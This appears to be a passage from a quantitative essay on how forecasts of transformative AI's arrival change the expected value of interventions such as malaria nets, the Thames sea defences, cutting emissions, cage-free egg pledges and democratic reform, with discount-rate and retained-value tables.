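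Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and lengthen lives quickly therefore has a reason to prefer nets now to nets in 2032. A child who dies in 2028 would miss those benefits, and by 2034 children at risk may not need nets. But AI is only one of the things that could protect children without a donor's nets. GiveWell already lowers its estimate for Uganda by about 32% because other funders might have paid for the nets, and it expects malaria vaccines to reduce the number of deaths left to prevent. For nets bought this year, the 32% cut is far larger than any reduction the broad forecast implies.

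## Climate adaptation: sea defences and faster measures

A malaria net provides nearly all its benefit within three years, while a sea defence may take ten years to build and then protect a coast into the next century. Much more of the sea defence's value therefore depends on transformative AI arriving late. Climate adaptation, or limiting the harm from a warmer climate, includes slow projects such as sea defences and faster ones such as flood warnings, hardier crops and better clinics. Published figures for London's tidal defences and for 320 development projects allow a comparison.

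### The Treasury's declining rates

For benefits this distant, the discount rate matters a great deal. British officials take theirs from the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising public spending. At the start of the year, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) set the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. In June an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), recommended 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same periods. The University of York (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, has confirmed the cut in the headline rate to 3%. The calculations below use 3% for the first 30 years and the review's recommended rates after that.

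Each rate applies only to its own stretch of years. A pound of benefit in year 60 is discounted at 3% for 30 years and at 2.5% for the other 30, so it is worth 1 ÷ (1.03³⁰ × 1.025³⁰), or 19.6p, today. A pound in year 100 is worth 7.8p, compared with 5.1p on the old schedule and 5.2p at a constant 3%.

The rates decline because, as Weitzman argued, uncertainty about the right rate gives the lower candidates more weight as the horizon lengthens. Freeman and Groom tested this on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary fluctuations in growth are too small to justify much of a decline, but that uncertainty about whether growth will settle at a permanently lower level does justify one. Many of the people they surveyed expect growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% a year over the next century. AI has presumably not transformed the economy in such futures, so the lower rates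 suit the late-AI worlds in which a sea defence provides most of its benefit.

The review also removes a way of counting AI twice. The old rate included 1 percentage point for "catastrophic risk", an unspecified mixture of existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete. Freeman and Groom keep the 1 point but justify it by the tendency of most projects to pay off best when the country is already doing well. They move obsolescence into the estimate of benefits, where a survival probability belongs.

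### A defence that lasts a century

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan covers tidal flooding in London and along the estuary until the end of the century. The government's guidance, *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*, puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, roughly 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected. The money pays for maintaining and raising the existing defences, securing land for future ones and replacing the Thames Barrier by 2070. According to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property.

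A rough check suggests this is good value. The cost averages £208 million a year. If a major flood would destroy about £32 billion, a tenth of the value of those homes, the plan pays for itself by preventing one such flood about every 150 years. This ignores discounting, but it also leaves out deaths and damage to anything other than homes, such as offices and railways.

The benefits should grow as the sea rises. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan's ten-year review, projects that sea levels that now occur once a century will occur every year by 2100. This hundredfold increase in frequency over 79 years is about 6% a year. The damage prevented would probably grow more slowly at first, because London's present defences already hold back a once-a-century tide.

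Suppose a defence takes ten years to build and works from year 11 to year 100. In year t it prevents damage worth 1.02ᵗ units, where one unit is the damage it would prevent in a year at today's sea level. This 2% growth nearly cancels the discount rate, so protection in year 100 is worth 0.56 units today, compared with 0.90 for year 11. If no benefits survive the cut-off, the conditional values are as follows.

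| Cut-off at the end of | 2036 | 2050 | 2076 | 2100 | 2126 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the defence, in units | 0 | 11.8 | 30.6 | 45.9 | 61.0 |

Under the broad forecast, the sea defence has an expected value of 13.9 units, which is 23% of the 61 units it would be worth if AI changed nothing. The forecast gives a 34% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2050, and those scenarios contribute 93% of the expected value. Benefits received after 2050 make up 64% of the expected value.

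The assumed growth rate affects these results less than one might expect. On the broad forecast, the defence retains 28% of its value with no growth and 18% with 4% growth. Its total value is about two and a half times as high with 4% growth, because later floods would be much worse. Evidence that the sea is rising faster therefore strengthens the case for the defence, even though a larger share of its value then depends on AI arriving late.

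### Measures that pay back in ten years

The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, reviewed 320 adaptation projects in agriculture, health, water and infrastructure across 12 countries. Development banks and other climate funders approved the projects, which cost $133 billion in total, between 2014 and 2024. The institute's paper, *Strengthening the investment case for climate adaptation* (WRI 2025), reports that every dollar generates more than $10 in benefits over ten years, with an average return of 27%. The benefits include disasters averted and the economic, social and environmental gains that projects bring in years without a disaster.

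The two headline figures, an average return of 27% a year and $10.50 in benefits per dollar over ten years, are hard to reconcile. If a dollar brought in $1.05 every year for ten years, the annual return would be over 100%. But a dollar growing at 26.5% a year reaches $10.50 after ten years, so the headline ratio may be the average return compounded over a decade. In that case, a typical project yields about 30 cents a year per dollar invested, which over ten years is worth $2.54 at a 3% discount rate. If the $10.50 is instead a sum of benefits spread evenly over the decade, it is worth $8.96 at the same discount rate. Both headline figures are also potential returns, which may differ from what the projects delivered.

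The retained value is the same on either reading. The table assumes the fast measures produce equal benefits in each of the first ten years and compares them with the sea defence. The last column gives the defence's break-even multiple against those measures.

| Forecast | Fast measures: retained value | Fast measures: late-world share | Sea defence: retained value | Sea defence: late-world share | Break-even multiple |
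|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 21% | 7% | 89% | 4.3 |
| Broad | 78% | 43% | 23% | 93% | 3.4 |
| Late | 92% | 65% | 39% | 94% | 2.3 |

On the short forecast, whether the fast measures are worth their cost depends on how WRI's ratio is read. If the ratio is $2.54 per dollar, they return only 76 cents on that forecast, though still $1.99 on the broad one. If it is $8.96, they return $2.68 even on the short forecast. Anyone who expects transformative AI very soon therefore needs to know how WRI calculated the ratio before using it.

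The comparison is also unfair to the Thames plan because it assumes that someone pays for the whole sea defence today, while the plan spreads its spending over more than seventy years. Suppose the cost of the illustrative defence is spread in equal yearly instalments until 2100, and the payments stop if AI makes the defence pointless. On the broad forecast, the expected cost falls to 44% of the full amount and the expected benefit falls to 23%, so the benefit per pound keeps 52% of its value instead of 23%. The break-even multiple drops from 3.4 to 1.5.

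Replacing the Thames Barrier by 2070 is the clearest example of how staging helps. London can leave the decision to later engineers, who will know whether transformative AI has arrived, and so avoid paying for a barrier it turns out not to need. If it had to pay now, the broad forecast would be a strong objection, since it gives only a 22% chance that AI will not have arrived by 2070. Staging helps less with the land, which planners may have to secure decades before construction.

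### Discount rate or forecast?

Freeman and Groom warn that appraisals over very long periods are hypersensitive to the discount rate, because any error in it compounds every year. The forecast's tail, the probability of very late arrival, is just as uncertain. Ord's 90th percentile for the arrival of AI is 100 years away. The table shows the factor by which the expected value of a single future benefit changes if that percentile moves from 50 years to 200, with the median still in 2038. It also shows the factor for moving the discount rate from one percentage point below the official rate to one point above it. The last column compares the short and late forecasts.

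| Benefit due in | Rate one point lower, against one point higher | 90th percentile of 200 years, against 50 | Late forecast, against short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 8.4 times |
| 60 years | 3.2 times | 3.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 100 years | 7.0 times | 5.9 times | 3.2 times |

Moving the rate by a point in either direction has about the same effect as halving or doubling the tail date, and both effects grow with the horizon. The choice between the short and late forecasts matters less as the horizon grows. At 30 years it matters far more than the rate, but at 100 years it matters less than half as much, because the forecasts differ most about the next few decades. By 2126, the chance that AI has not arrived is 6% in the short forecast and 20% in the late one.

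For a project with a thirty-year life, then, an evaluator should spend most of the effort on the forecast. At sixty years the forecast still matters somewhat more than the discount rate, but at a hundred the discount rate deserves more attention. It is easy to get the rate wrong by one percentage point. The review gives a plausible range for each parameter behind its risk-free rate, and setting them all to their lowest or highest values produces rates from 0% to 3.1%.

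Allowing for AI also makes the value of the whole defence less sensitive to the discount rate. Lowering the rate by one percentage point raises that value by 72% if AI changes nothing, but by 52% under the broad forecast, because the distant years most affected by the rate are also the least likely to count.

Freeman and Groom nevertheless recommend that officials stop testing appraisals against alternative rates. They argue that the Treasury should state one best view of what the future is worth, and that departments should show undiscounted benefits by period so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. Listing benefits by period would also let anyone apply an AI forecast to them. But a single rate hides how much of a century-long project's value depends on a judgement about economic growth in the 2090s.

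One exception could favour sea defences. The review recommends a discount rate of only 1.5%, falling to 1% after 30 years and 0.75% after 75, for projects whose benefits come mainly when society as a whole is in trouble, such as pandemic preparations. A barrier against ordinary floods wouldn't qualify, but one that protects a capital city from a flood large enough to damage the national economy might.

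### What the defence is worth in each world

So far the defence has prevented the same damage in every world until its cut-off, and nothing afterwards. Neither assumption is safe.

If transformative AI arrives late, people will be poorer than AI optimists expect, which makes protection only slightly more valuable to them. If income grows at 1% a year instead of 1.5%, the review's figures imply a discount rate 0.625 percentage points lower, which raises the value of future protection. But slower growth also leaves less to protect. If property values keep pace with incomes, the damage prevented grows 0.5 percentage points more slowly. The two effects nearly cancel, so even a century from now protection is worth only about 13% more.

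Further warming matters more. If AI does not arrive in time to speed up clean energy, and the damage the defence prevents after 2050 is 50% larger as a result, the defence's expected value on the broad forecast rises by about a third, from 13.9 to 18.3 units. The late-world share rises only from 93% to 95% because it was already high.

If transformative AI arrives early, the sea will still rise, so a sea defence could still be useful. It loses its value if a catastrophe kills the people behind it, if they move away, or if AI makes a replacement so cheap that having the old one hardly matters.

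The last possibility limits the value after arrival. Once people can build a new defence, the existing one is worth at most the cost of replacing it plus the damage it prevents in the meantime. Suppose the defence costs 15 units, and AI arrives in 2050 and lets engineers build an equivalent within three years at a tenth of the price. The old defence then prevents 2.3 units of damage during those three years and saves replacement costs worth 0.7 units in today's terms. Its total value is 14.8 units, compared with 11.8 if it is worth nothing after AI arrives and 61 if AI changes nothing. Planning disputes and land purchases could extend rebuilding well beyond three years, and each year of delay adds about three quarters of a unit to the old defence's value.

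AI might also make the protected property far more valuable. Suppose incomes grow at 8% a year after AI arrives instead of 1.5%, and property values keep pace. The cost of flood damage would then grow 6.5 percentage points faster. The review's figures imply a discount rate about 8.1 points higher with AI, so protection would lose only about 1.6% of its value a year relative to the no-AI case.

An evaluator who thinks that, on average, half of the remaining benefits survive AI's arrival should therefore use very different figures.

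| Forecast | Retained value, nothing survives | Retained value, half survives | Late-world share, nothing survives | Late-world share, half survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7% | 53% | 89% | 12% |
| Broad | 23% | 61% | 93% | 45% |
| Late | 39% | 70% | 94% | 70% |

If half of the post-arrival value survives, the short and late forecasts differ by only 17 percentage points on retained value. For a physical structure, the likely price of replacing it after AI arrives deserves more study than the date of arrival. The same applies to some fast measures, though only about a fifth of their value is at stake on the broad forecast. A grain store stays useful after AI arrives, but AI could make an early-warning system obsolete by forecasting the weather better.

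### Cutting emissions

Keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air does good for longer than any sea defence. Economists measure the benefit with the social cost of carbon, the discounted total of the damage an extra tonne would do. The tonne produces most of its warming within about ten years, and that warming lasts for centuries, so the damage begins almost at once but most of it is far off.

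Suppose the damage from a tonne of emissions rises steadily for ten years and then stays at a constant share of an economy growing by 1.5% a year. The calculation stops after 125 years, HM Treasury's limit for present-value calculations since 2018. At the review's discount rates, 74% of the present value of the damage comes after 2050 and 29% after 2100. Both shares are larger if each further degree of warming does more harm than the last.

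The table gives the retained value of preventing that damage, assuming again that nothing survives AI's arrival. The last row is for a policy that prevents no emissions until fifteen years from now, such as research into a new clean technology.

| | Short | Broad | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adaptation | 30% | 78% | 92% |
| Tonne avoided now | 8% | 26% | 43% |
| Sea defence | 7% | 23% | 39% |
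| Tonne avoided in 2041 | 6% | 18% | 33% |

Some people who expect AI soon argue that climate donors should shift from cutting emissions to adaptation. They say that if transformative AI arrives within a couple of decades, the climate disasters that matter are the ones that could strike before it, such as extreme weather on several continents at once or the failure of an ocean current, and that cuts made today would barely affect those. The table supports this argument for fast adaptation, which keeps three times as much of its value as a tonne of emissions avoided now on the broad forecast, but not for sea defences paid for up front, which lose slightly more of their value than the tonne does.

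Even on the late forecast, a tonne of emissions avoided now keeps 43% of its value, while fast adaptation keeps 92%, which is a large difference within a climate portfolio. One climate grantmaker has argued that shorter timelines should mainly persuade donors to fund work on AI risk, and should change priorities within climate only a little. For example, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2032 only somewhat reduces the value of an action that takes effect that year. This is correct for a single year, and the late forecast gives a similar chance of 9%. But the benefits of cutting emissions are spread over more than a century, so the chance of transformative AI by 2032 understates the loss.

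The grantmaker's other points are stronger. Most climate tipping points, where a system such as an ice sheet passes into a state that is hard to reverse, take decades to play out. The chance of a sudden catastrophe in the next twenty years is therefore low, which reduces the expected value of preparing for one. The grantmaker also doubts that anyone knows what rapid AI progress would do to the climate. It might make clean energy cheap, or make everyone rich enough to fly more and eat more meat.

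That doubt bears on the table's assumption that a tonne avoided today is worth nothing after AI arrives. If AI makes it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air, avoiding a tonne is worth at most the cost of removing it later plus the damage it would do in the meantime, a ceiling like the one on the sea defence. Removal can't restore an ice sheet that has already begun an irreversible collapse, though, so cuts that prevent such a collapse would keep more of their value. For a tonne avoided now to retain as much of its value as fast adaptation does on the broad forecast, about 70% of its remaining benefits would have to survive AI's arrival. That would happen only if AI neither replaced fossil fuels quickly nor made it possible to remove their emissions.

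## Cage-free egg commitments

Over the past decade, animal charities have persuaded many supermarkets, restaurants and food manufacturers to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A kept pledge improves the lives of a new flock every year or two, so most of its value depends on how long it keeps changing what farmers do. These pledges may not last as long after transformative AI arrives as a sea wall would.

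European law has banned the small "battery" cage since 2012, but Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the law still allows larger "enriched" cages. In Poland, a pledge therefore moves hens from enriched cages to barns or other cage-free housing.

### Twenty-six years of impact

In 2024 the charity Anima International hired two researchers, Saulius Šimčikas and Nuño Sempere, to assess its Polish programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* (Šimčikas, 2025) estimates that each dollar of future cage-free spending will improve 62 years of hens' lives. Many of the inputs are guesses by Anima's staff. In *Stories that numbers tell about Otwarte Klatki* (the group's Polish name), Sempere (2024) thought the early estimates of future work were much less reliable than those of past work, which can be checked against a record.

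To work out how long a pledge matters, Šimčikas estimates the share of a company's hens that would be cage-free each year with the pledge, subtracts the share that would be cage-free if nobody had campaigned, and multiplies the difference by the probability that the pledge is still relevant. Adding up the results for every year gives 26 years. The share with the pledge slowly falls as companies merge, forget their pledges or break them. The share without it rises, mainly because the EU may ban cages. The people Šimčikas asked expected a ban to take effect around 2055.

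A pledge stops mattering if a catastrophe strikes, if cultured meat replaces farming, or if breeders produce hens that don't suffer. Šimčikas puts the yearly chance of such a change at 1.5% until 2049, 2.5% from 2050 to 2150 and 1% after that, which gives a median of 37 years before a pledge stops mattering. These rates draw on a forecast that people will slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as they do now, but only 12% as many in 2122. When a reader asked how to allow for short AI timelines, Šimčikas agreed that one could raise the yearly rates.

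### The curve with AI in it

*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Vaintrob and West, 2025) adjusts for transformative AI with a curve that cuts the median from 37 years to 9. Vaintrob and West, who work mainly on AI, spent two or three days on the review after Anima asked for advice. They expect AI to have changed almost everything about the world by about 2035. They call the curve oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it, but they feel fairly strongly that campaigners should make some adjustment of this kind.

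They describe a simple version as a loss of 10% a year, but applying that loss from the first year gives a median of only 6.6 years. A median of nine years fits either a constant loss of 7.4% a year or three years at Šimčikas's original rate followed by a loss of 10% a year. The table includes both versions because they differ in how many pledges still matter after 2050.

Suppose a campaign that starts now wins a pledge covering a million hens. Many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, according to *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025), so in this example the hens leave their cages after four years, at the start of 2031. Without the pledge, the law would have freed them at the end of 2055, so the pledge improves 25 million hen-years if nothing interferes. The table applies each curve to those years, with no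 discounting and no value after the cut-off. The loss in the first row covers every kind of upheaval.

| Curve | Median, in years | Hen-years improved, in millions | Retained value | Late-world share | Late-year share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Šimčikas | 37 | 19.3 | 77% | 88% | 17% |
| Vaintrob and West, as 7.4% a year | 9 | 7.8 | 31% | 48% | 8% |
| Vaintrob and West, as 10% a year after three years | 9 | 7.2 | 29% | 34% | 5% |
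| 10% a year from the start | 6.6 | 5.5 | 22% | 34% | 5% |
| Short forecast | 1 | 3.0 | 12% | 52% | 10% |
| Broad forecast | 12 | 11.4 | 46% | 73% | 14% |
| Late forecast | 31 | 18.2 | 73% | 82% | 15% |

Šimčikas's curve gives nearly the same retained value as the late forecast, while Vaintrob and West's gives a value between those of the short and broad forecasts. The two versions of their curve give nearly the same retained value, but the late-world share is 48% on one and 34% on the other. Vaintrob and West also suggest a cruder rule of ignoring any benefits more than ten years from now. That would leave only the six million hen-years up to 2036, about half the broad forecast's figure and twice the short one's.

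The estimate of 62 hen-years per dollar already reflects the yearly losses Šimčikas assumed. The broad forecast lowers it to between 29 and 37, depending on how much of those losses was meant to account for AI.

The assumed date of the EU ban matters about as much as AI. If the ban took effect after 2040 instead of 2055, the pledge would improve 10 million hen-years with no AI and 6 million on the broad forecast. The late-world share would fall from 73% to 56%. Evaluators disagree widely about this kind of date. Figures from the charity incubator Ambitious Impact imply that cage-free work in the Middle East brings about 9 years of benefit, while Šimčikas would allow perhaps 40 years in Turkey, where there seems to be no other route to change. Sempere argues that a standard 40-year assumption at Open Philanthropy gives uncertain distant gains too much weight relative to assured ones.

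### Time lost before the hens benefit

The four-year wait removes a large share of the pledge's value when AI may come soon. On the short forecast, the pledge would improve 4.6 million hen-years if the hens left their cages at once, but the wait reduces this to 3.0 million, a loss of 36%. On Šimčikas's curve, the loss is 17%.

*What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (2025) explains that cage-free pledges take time to fulfill because egg producers have to refit their barns or build new ones, which can take months or years. Producers who expect a change may start early, so the pledges that surprise the industry are likely to take the longest, and they probably also change the most. Someone who works on corporate pledges replied that many companies phase in the change from the day they sign, and that newer pledges set shorter milestones.

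Recent results in Poland fit both accounts. In the *EA organisation updates thread April 2026* (2026), Anima reported that Aldi Poland had become fully cage-free, ten years after its pledge. The wholesaler Eurocash confirmed that it would drop fresh caged eggs by 2026 and processed ones from its own brands by 2027. Anima's current cage-free work is mostly holding companies to promises they have already made, and some of it could produce results sooner than assumed in the table.

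Some alternatives take effect even sooner, such as stunning machines, which a fishing boat or slaughter plant can use as soon as they are installed. Šimčikas compares programmes by the suffering-adjusted days they avert per dollar, a unit that accounts for the species and the intensity of pain. Anima International quotes 1,947 for its past cage-free work, but the figure for future work, which is the relevant one for a donor deciding now, is 540. Animal Charity Evaluators put one charity's electrical stunning of shrimp at 481. On the broad forecast, the cage-free figure drops to between 255 and 320. The shrimp figure drops only to about 370 if the stunners start work within a year and last ten, which puts shrimp stunning ahead of cage-free work.

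That reversal depends on how much weight brief, intense pain deserves. Šimčikas surveyed a few dozen people, and their answers gave such pain far more weight than suffering-adjusted days do. With the survey's weights, a shrimp-stunning programme beats cage-free work by a factor of 500, and no AI forecast could change the ranking.

### Would anyone still honour the pledge?

All these figures assume that a pledge does no good after AI arrives. Vaintrob and West defend this assumption with the example of McDonald's. They see no particular reason why the company would keep a promise about eggs once the economy no longer needs human labour, and McDonald's, cages or eggs might not exist by then. Vaintrob and West therefore recommend counting no later benefit unless there is a specific reason to expect it to last.

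Vaintrob and West argue that without a concrete reason to expect a good effect, a bad one is about as likely. This counts against the view that even a small chance of a commitment lasting is worth counting because a transformed world could contain a vast number of animals. In a comment, West gives the example of a declaration that grants every being a right not to have its genes modified, which, if it became permanent law, could stop anyone from breeding farm animals that feel less pain. The argument is strong against attempts to fix values for centuries ahead. It is weaker against a pledge about Polish hens, where the likelier failure is that the promise has no effect, though its value would then also be zero.

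Lewis Bollard, a prominent funder of farm animal campaigns, questioned the rule by listing six possible versions of 2050. In three of them the pledge is irrelevant, because no physical humans remain, food has changed completely, or people no longer want McDonald's. In the other three, McDonald's survives a radical transformation, AI matters about as much as the internet, or artificial general intelligence is never developed. Bollard didn't think the first three were obviously more likely than the others. West answered that a 40% rise in egg prices already gives companies enough of an excuse to abandon pledges, so an upheaval of the whole economy surely would too. A world that can run restaurants without people would also probably soon develop something more profitable than cages.

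Much of this disagreement is about the forecast. Michael Dickens, another commenter, put 80% on the first two futures and 15% on artificial general intelligence not arriving. The broad and late forecasts put the chance of no transformative AI by 2050 much higher than 15%. The table already counts those worlds in full, so only Bollard's fourth future, where McDonald's survives the transformation, is a reason to raise the value after arrival.

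The best argument for expecting that future is cultural. Most people alive after a rapid transition would be people alive now, and Michael St Jules argued that their tastes would change only to a limited extent in ten years. Some would refuse cultured meat for religious or political reasons, and AI could make many of them rich enough to buy far more animal products. Cultured meat also faces an economic barrier, because companies still sell it only on a very small scale.

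But a pledge could stop doing good even if people kept eating eggs. St Jules also pointed out that consumers might become so rich that they would buy cage-free eggs anyway, hardly noticing the extra cost. A pledge keeps its value only if people still farm hens, companies still honour the promise, and the hens would otherwise have been in cages. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, an eighth of the remaining value survives. On the broad forecast, this raises the total from 11.4 to 13.1 million hen-years and lowers the late-world share from 73% to 63%. The default of zero surviving value therefore slightly undervalues pledges, but the correction is much smaller than the gap between forecasts.

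### Why AI might be late

As with other slow programmes, what a pledge achieves if AI arrives late depends on the reason for the delay. Vaintrob and West give the example of a nuclear war that sets back both science and animal advocacy. Campaigners would also lack the help that powerful AI might have given them.

If a disaster causes the delay in one late world out of five and ends the pledge's effect after 2035, the pledge's expected value on the broad forecast falls from 11.4 to 10.1 million hen-years, and its late-world share falls from 73% to 69%. The loss is modest because most late worlds still avoid such a disaster. Someone who thinks only a catastrophe could delay AI until 2050 should cut the value much further. Šimčikas's yearly losses already allow for societal collapse, so an evaluator who keeps them shouldn't also deduct the loss from a disaster.

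### Laws and cages

Laws may last longer than company pledges. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 US state policies that went to close referendums after 1900. Chance largely decides a close vote, so comparing policies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed isolates the effect of passing. Passing raised the probability that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. None of these policies has yet been through the arrival of transformative AI, but the finding is a more specific reason to expect laws to persist than anyone has offered for company pledges.

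Laws are slower, though. Suppose a campaign wins a cage ban for the same million hens, and it takes effect in 2037, six years after the pledge would have. If no benefits last beyond AI's arrival, the ban improves 7.4 million hen-years on the broad forecast, compared with 11.4 million for the pledge. To match the pledge, the ban would have to keep about 35% of its remaining benefits after AI arrives. In Šimčikas's model, an EU ban also ends the pledge's contribution, because the hens would then be out of cages anyway. If pledges help bring about a ban, they deserve some credit for it, but Šimčikas leaves out effects on policy as too uncertain to quantify.

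Equipment supply may also make the change last. Open Philanthropy reported from the world's largest poultry trade show that almost all hen-housing makers had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe, so farmers who wanted to return to cages would struggle to buy them. This also suggests that part of the shift would now continue without further campaigning, which lowers the value of an additional dollar even if transformative AI never arrives.

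Vaintrob and West worry that laws could also keep factory farms running after people stop wanting the meat, and they think parts of US law are unusually likely to survive the transition to transformative AI. For example, the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products. If a cage ban survived alongside such a rule, it would keep helping hens long after AI arrived, so advocates who want lasting effects have more reason to work on legislation than on pledges.

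## Institution-building: democratic reform and state capacity

Unlike a cage ban, democratic reform changes who makes the rules, and researchers have measured how long its economic benefits take to appear. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, as the share that were democracies rose from 31.5% to 64.1%. They recorded 122 democratisations and 71 reversals, and estimated how these changes affected income per person.

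### Twenty-five years to build up

Dictatorships tend to collapse when the economy is in trouble, Acemoglu told MIT News, so a new democracy spends its first years recovering. Comparing its income with other countries' therefore makes democracy look worse than it is, while measuring growth from the bottom of the slump overstates its benefits. The study's main method compares countries whose incomes followed a similar course over the previous four years, and adjusts for permanent differences between countries and for good and bad years worldwide.

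By this method, income is about 0.8% higher in the year of the transition. Most of that gain carries over into the next year, and a similar amount joins it:

gain(s) = 0.787 + 1.238 × gain(s − 1) − 0.207 × gain(s − 2) − 0.026 × gain(s − 3) − 0.043 × gain(s − 4)

gain(s) is the percentage by which income s years after the transition exceeds what it would otherwise have been. The formula gives 6% after five years, 10% after ten and 17% after 25, and approaches about 21% in the long run.

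A second method, which doesn't assume that gains follow any formula, finds gains of 3–4% after five to nine years, about 7% after ten to fourteen, 13–14% after fifteen to nineteen, and 24% after twenty to twenty-four. A third relies on democracy's tendency to spread in regional waves, as it did in eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse, so the timing depends more on a country's neighbours than on its own prospects. This method finds a gain of about 25% after 25 years.

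A 20% gain in income per person is large, but Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that it explains hardly any of the gap between rich democracies and poor dictatorships. Average income per person in the sample was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 in non-democracies, so adding 20% to the lower figure closes about 7% of the gap.

The most serious criticism is of the parallel-trends assumption that worldwide forces such as new technology raise every country's income equally. If the countries best placed to use new technology are also the most likely to democratise, the estimated effect of democracy includes growth that would have happened anyway. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) uses the same data but lets each country respond to worldwide forces in its own way. The estimated long-run gain falls from 21% to 4–6% and is at best marginally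 significant. It also builds up much faster, with more than half in place after three years.

Acemoglu and colleagues had similarly found that the long-run gain dropped to 6% when they gave each country its own straight-line trend. Such corrections may go too far, because a gain that accumulates over 25 years looks much like a trend, and most countries have only about 40 years of data. Correcting for another known flaw, a bias that arises in short data series, raises the estimate. In *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019), the long-run effect is 16% without that correction and mostly 21–26% with it.

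Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, find instead that democracy reduced growth in 2001–2019. They estimate that a rise in democracy equal to a third of the gap between China and the United States cut growth by about two percentage points a year. To isolate the effect, they use historical influences on democracy, such as the death rates of European settlers in the colonies. But those influences may affect growth in other ways, and Narita and Sudo concede that none of them is ideal. If their estimates are right, democratic reform does the most damage in worlds where AI comes late.

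### How much depends on late arrival

Suppose outside support, such as help with running elections or training judges, leads a country to democratise in 2032. One point represents a 1% increase in income for one year. The discount rate is 2.6%, the rate used for deworming, which also raises incomes by a percentage. The calculation stops after fifty years, the period the data cover. If AI changed nothing, the reform would be worth 311 points, or about three years' income. The table assumes that the reform's benefits end when transformative AI arrives.

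| Forecast | Expected value, in points | Retained value | Late-world share | Late-year share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24 | 8% | 80% | 53% |
| Broad | 96 | 31% | 90% | 52% |
| Late | 165 | 53% | 92% | 53% |

On the broad forecast, only the sea defence has a higher late-world share than democratic reform. This is partly because the benefits build up slowly and partly because the reform takes five years to win. If the country democratised in 2027 instead, the reform would retain 37% of its value and its late-world share would be 80%, close to the figures for deworming.

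These figures assume that democracy is permanent and that the country would never have democratised without help. But the sample suggests that a non-democracy has a 3.6% chance of democratising each year and a democracy has a 2% chance of reverting, based on the number of transitions divided by the years countries spent under each system. Accounting for both possibilities cuts the reform's value in half. The next table compares the versions on the broad forecast. In the second row, the gain is zero for the first five years and stays at 21% after the thirtieth.

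| Path of the income gain | Points if AI changed nothing | Retained value | Late-world share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 311 | 31% | 90% |
| Estimate without a formula | 315 | 28% | 95% |
| Main estimate, with reversals and unaided reform | 149 | 36% | 84% |
| Pesaran and Smith | 126 | 35% | 84% |

The estimated benefit therefore varies by more than a factor of two depending on the disputed effect of democracy on growth, but the share that comes from worlds where transformative AI arrives late stays between 84% and 95%.

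The value of the support is the value of reform multiplied by the amount the support adds to the chance of reform. In a country of 20 million people who earn $2,000 a year, a point of annual income is worth $400 million. Raising the chance of reform by one percentage point is worth $1.2 billion if AI changes nothing and $385 million on the broad forecast. This increase in the chance of reform is the least reliable number in the calculation, since a donor can rarely tell whether a country would have reformed without help. It cancels out of the retained value and the late-world share, as long as it doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

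### An institution in place when AI arrives

The arguments that a cause's gains won't survive the arrival of transformative AI apply less to institution-building than to some other causes. A country's institutions may determine who gets the income from AI, what the police can do with it, and whether a small group can use it to stay in power, so an institution that already works when AI arrives could be worth more afterwards than before.

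Democratic reform could also be worth more if transformative AI arrives early than if it arrives late. A country that misses a chance to reform in 2032, but has a 3.6% chance of democratising each year after that, has almost even odds of doing so by 2050. If AI arrives in 2035, there is little time for that, and the chance may not come again. This is because, as Rethink Priorities explains, rulers have often shared power when they needed a productive workforce, which let workers bargain for schools, rights and better government. Automation weakens that bargaining position, and cheap surveillance makes it easier for rulers to suppress dissent than to earn support by providing public services.

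To reverse the result, the institution would have to be worth about 350 points after AI arrives in each world where AI comes between 2032 and 2050. This assumes it has no value after arrival if AI comes before the reform or after 2050. On the broad forecast, the average late world is worth 256 points and the average early world 15. The late-world share equals the probability of a late world, 34%, when the two averages are equal, so the institution must add 241 points to the early-world average. Only 68% of early worlds leave time for the reform, so it must be worth 241 ÷ 0.68, or about 350 points, in each of those.

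| Forecast | Probability of a late world | Value after arrival that makes the late-world share equal to it | Value that makes the share half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6% | 1,300 points | 2,700 points |
| Broad | 34% | 350 points | 920 points |
| Late | 60% | 270 points | 1,060 points |

For comparison, the whole reform is worth 311 points without AI. The threshold is highest under the short forecast because AI usually arrives before the country has reformed. If the institution had the same value whenever AI arrived, the broad late-world share could never fall below 43%, however large that value was.

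Suppose that AI arrives in 2038, and that ordinary people's incomes then grow for thirty years by 8% a year if the country shares the gains and by 3% if an elite keeps them. If each doubling of income does equal good, sharing is worth about 980 points. The reform would have to raise the chance of sharing by 36 percentage points to reach the first threshold of 350 points, and by 94 percentage points to reach the second.

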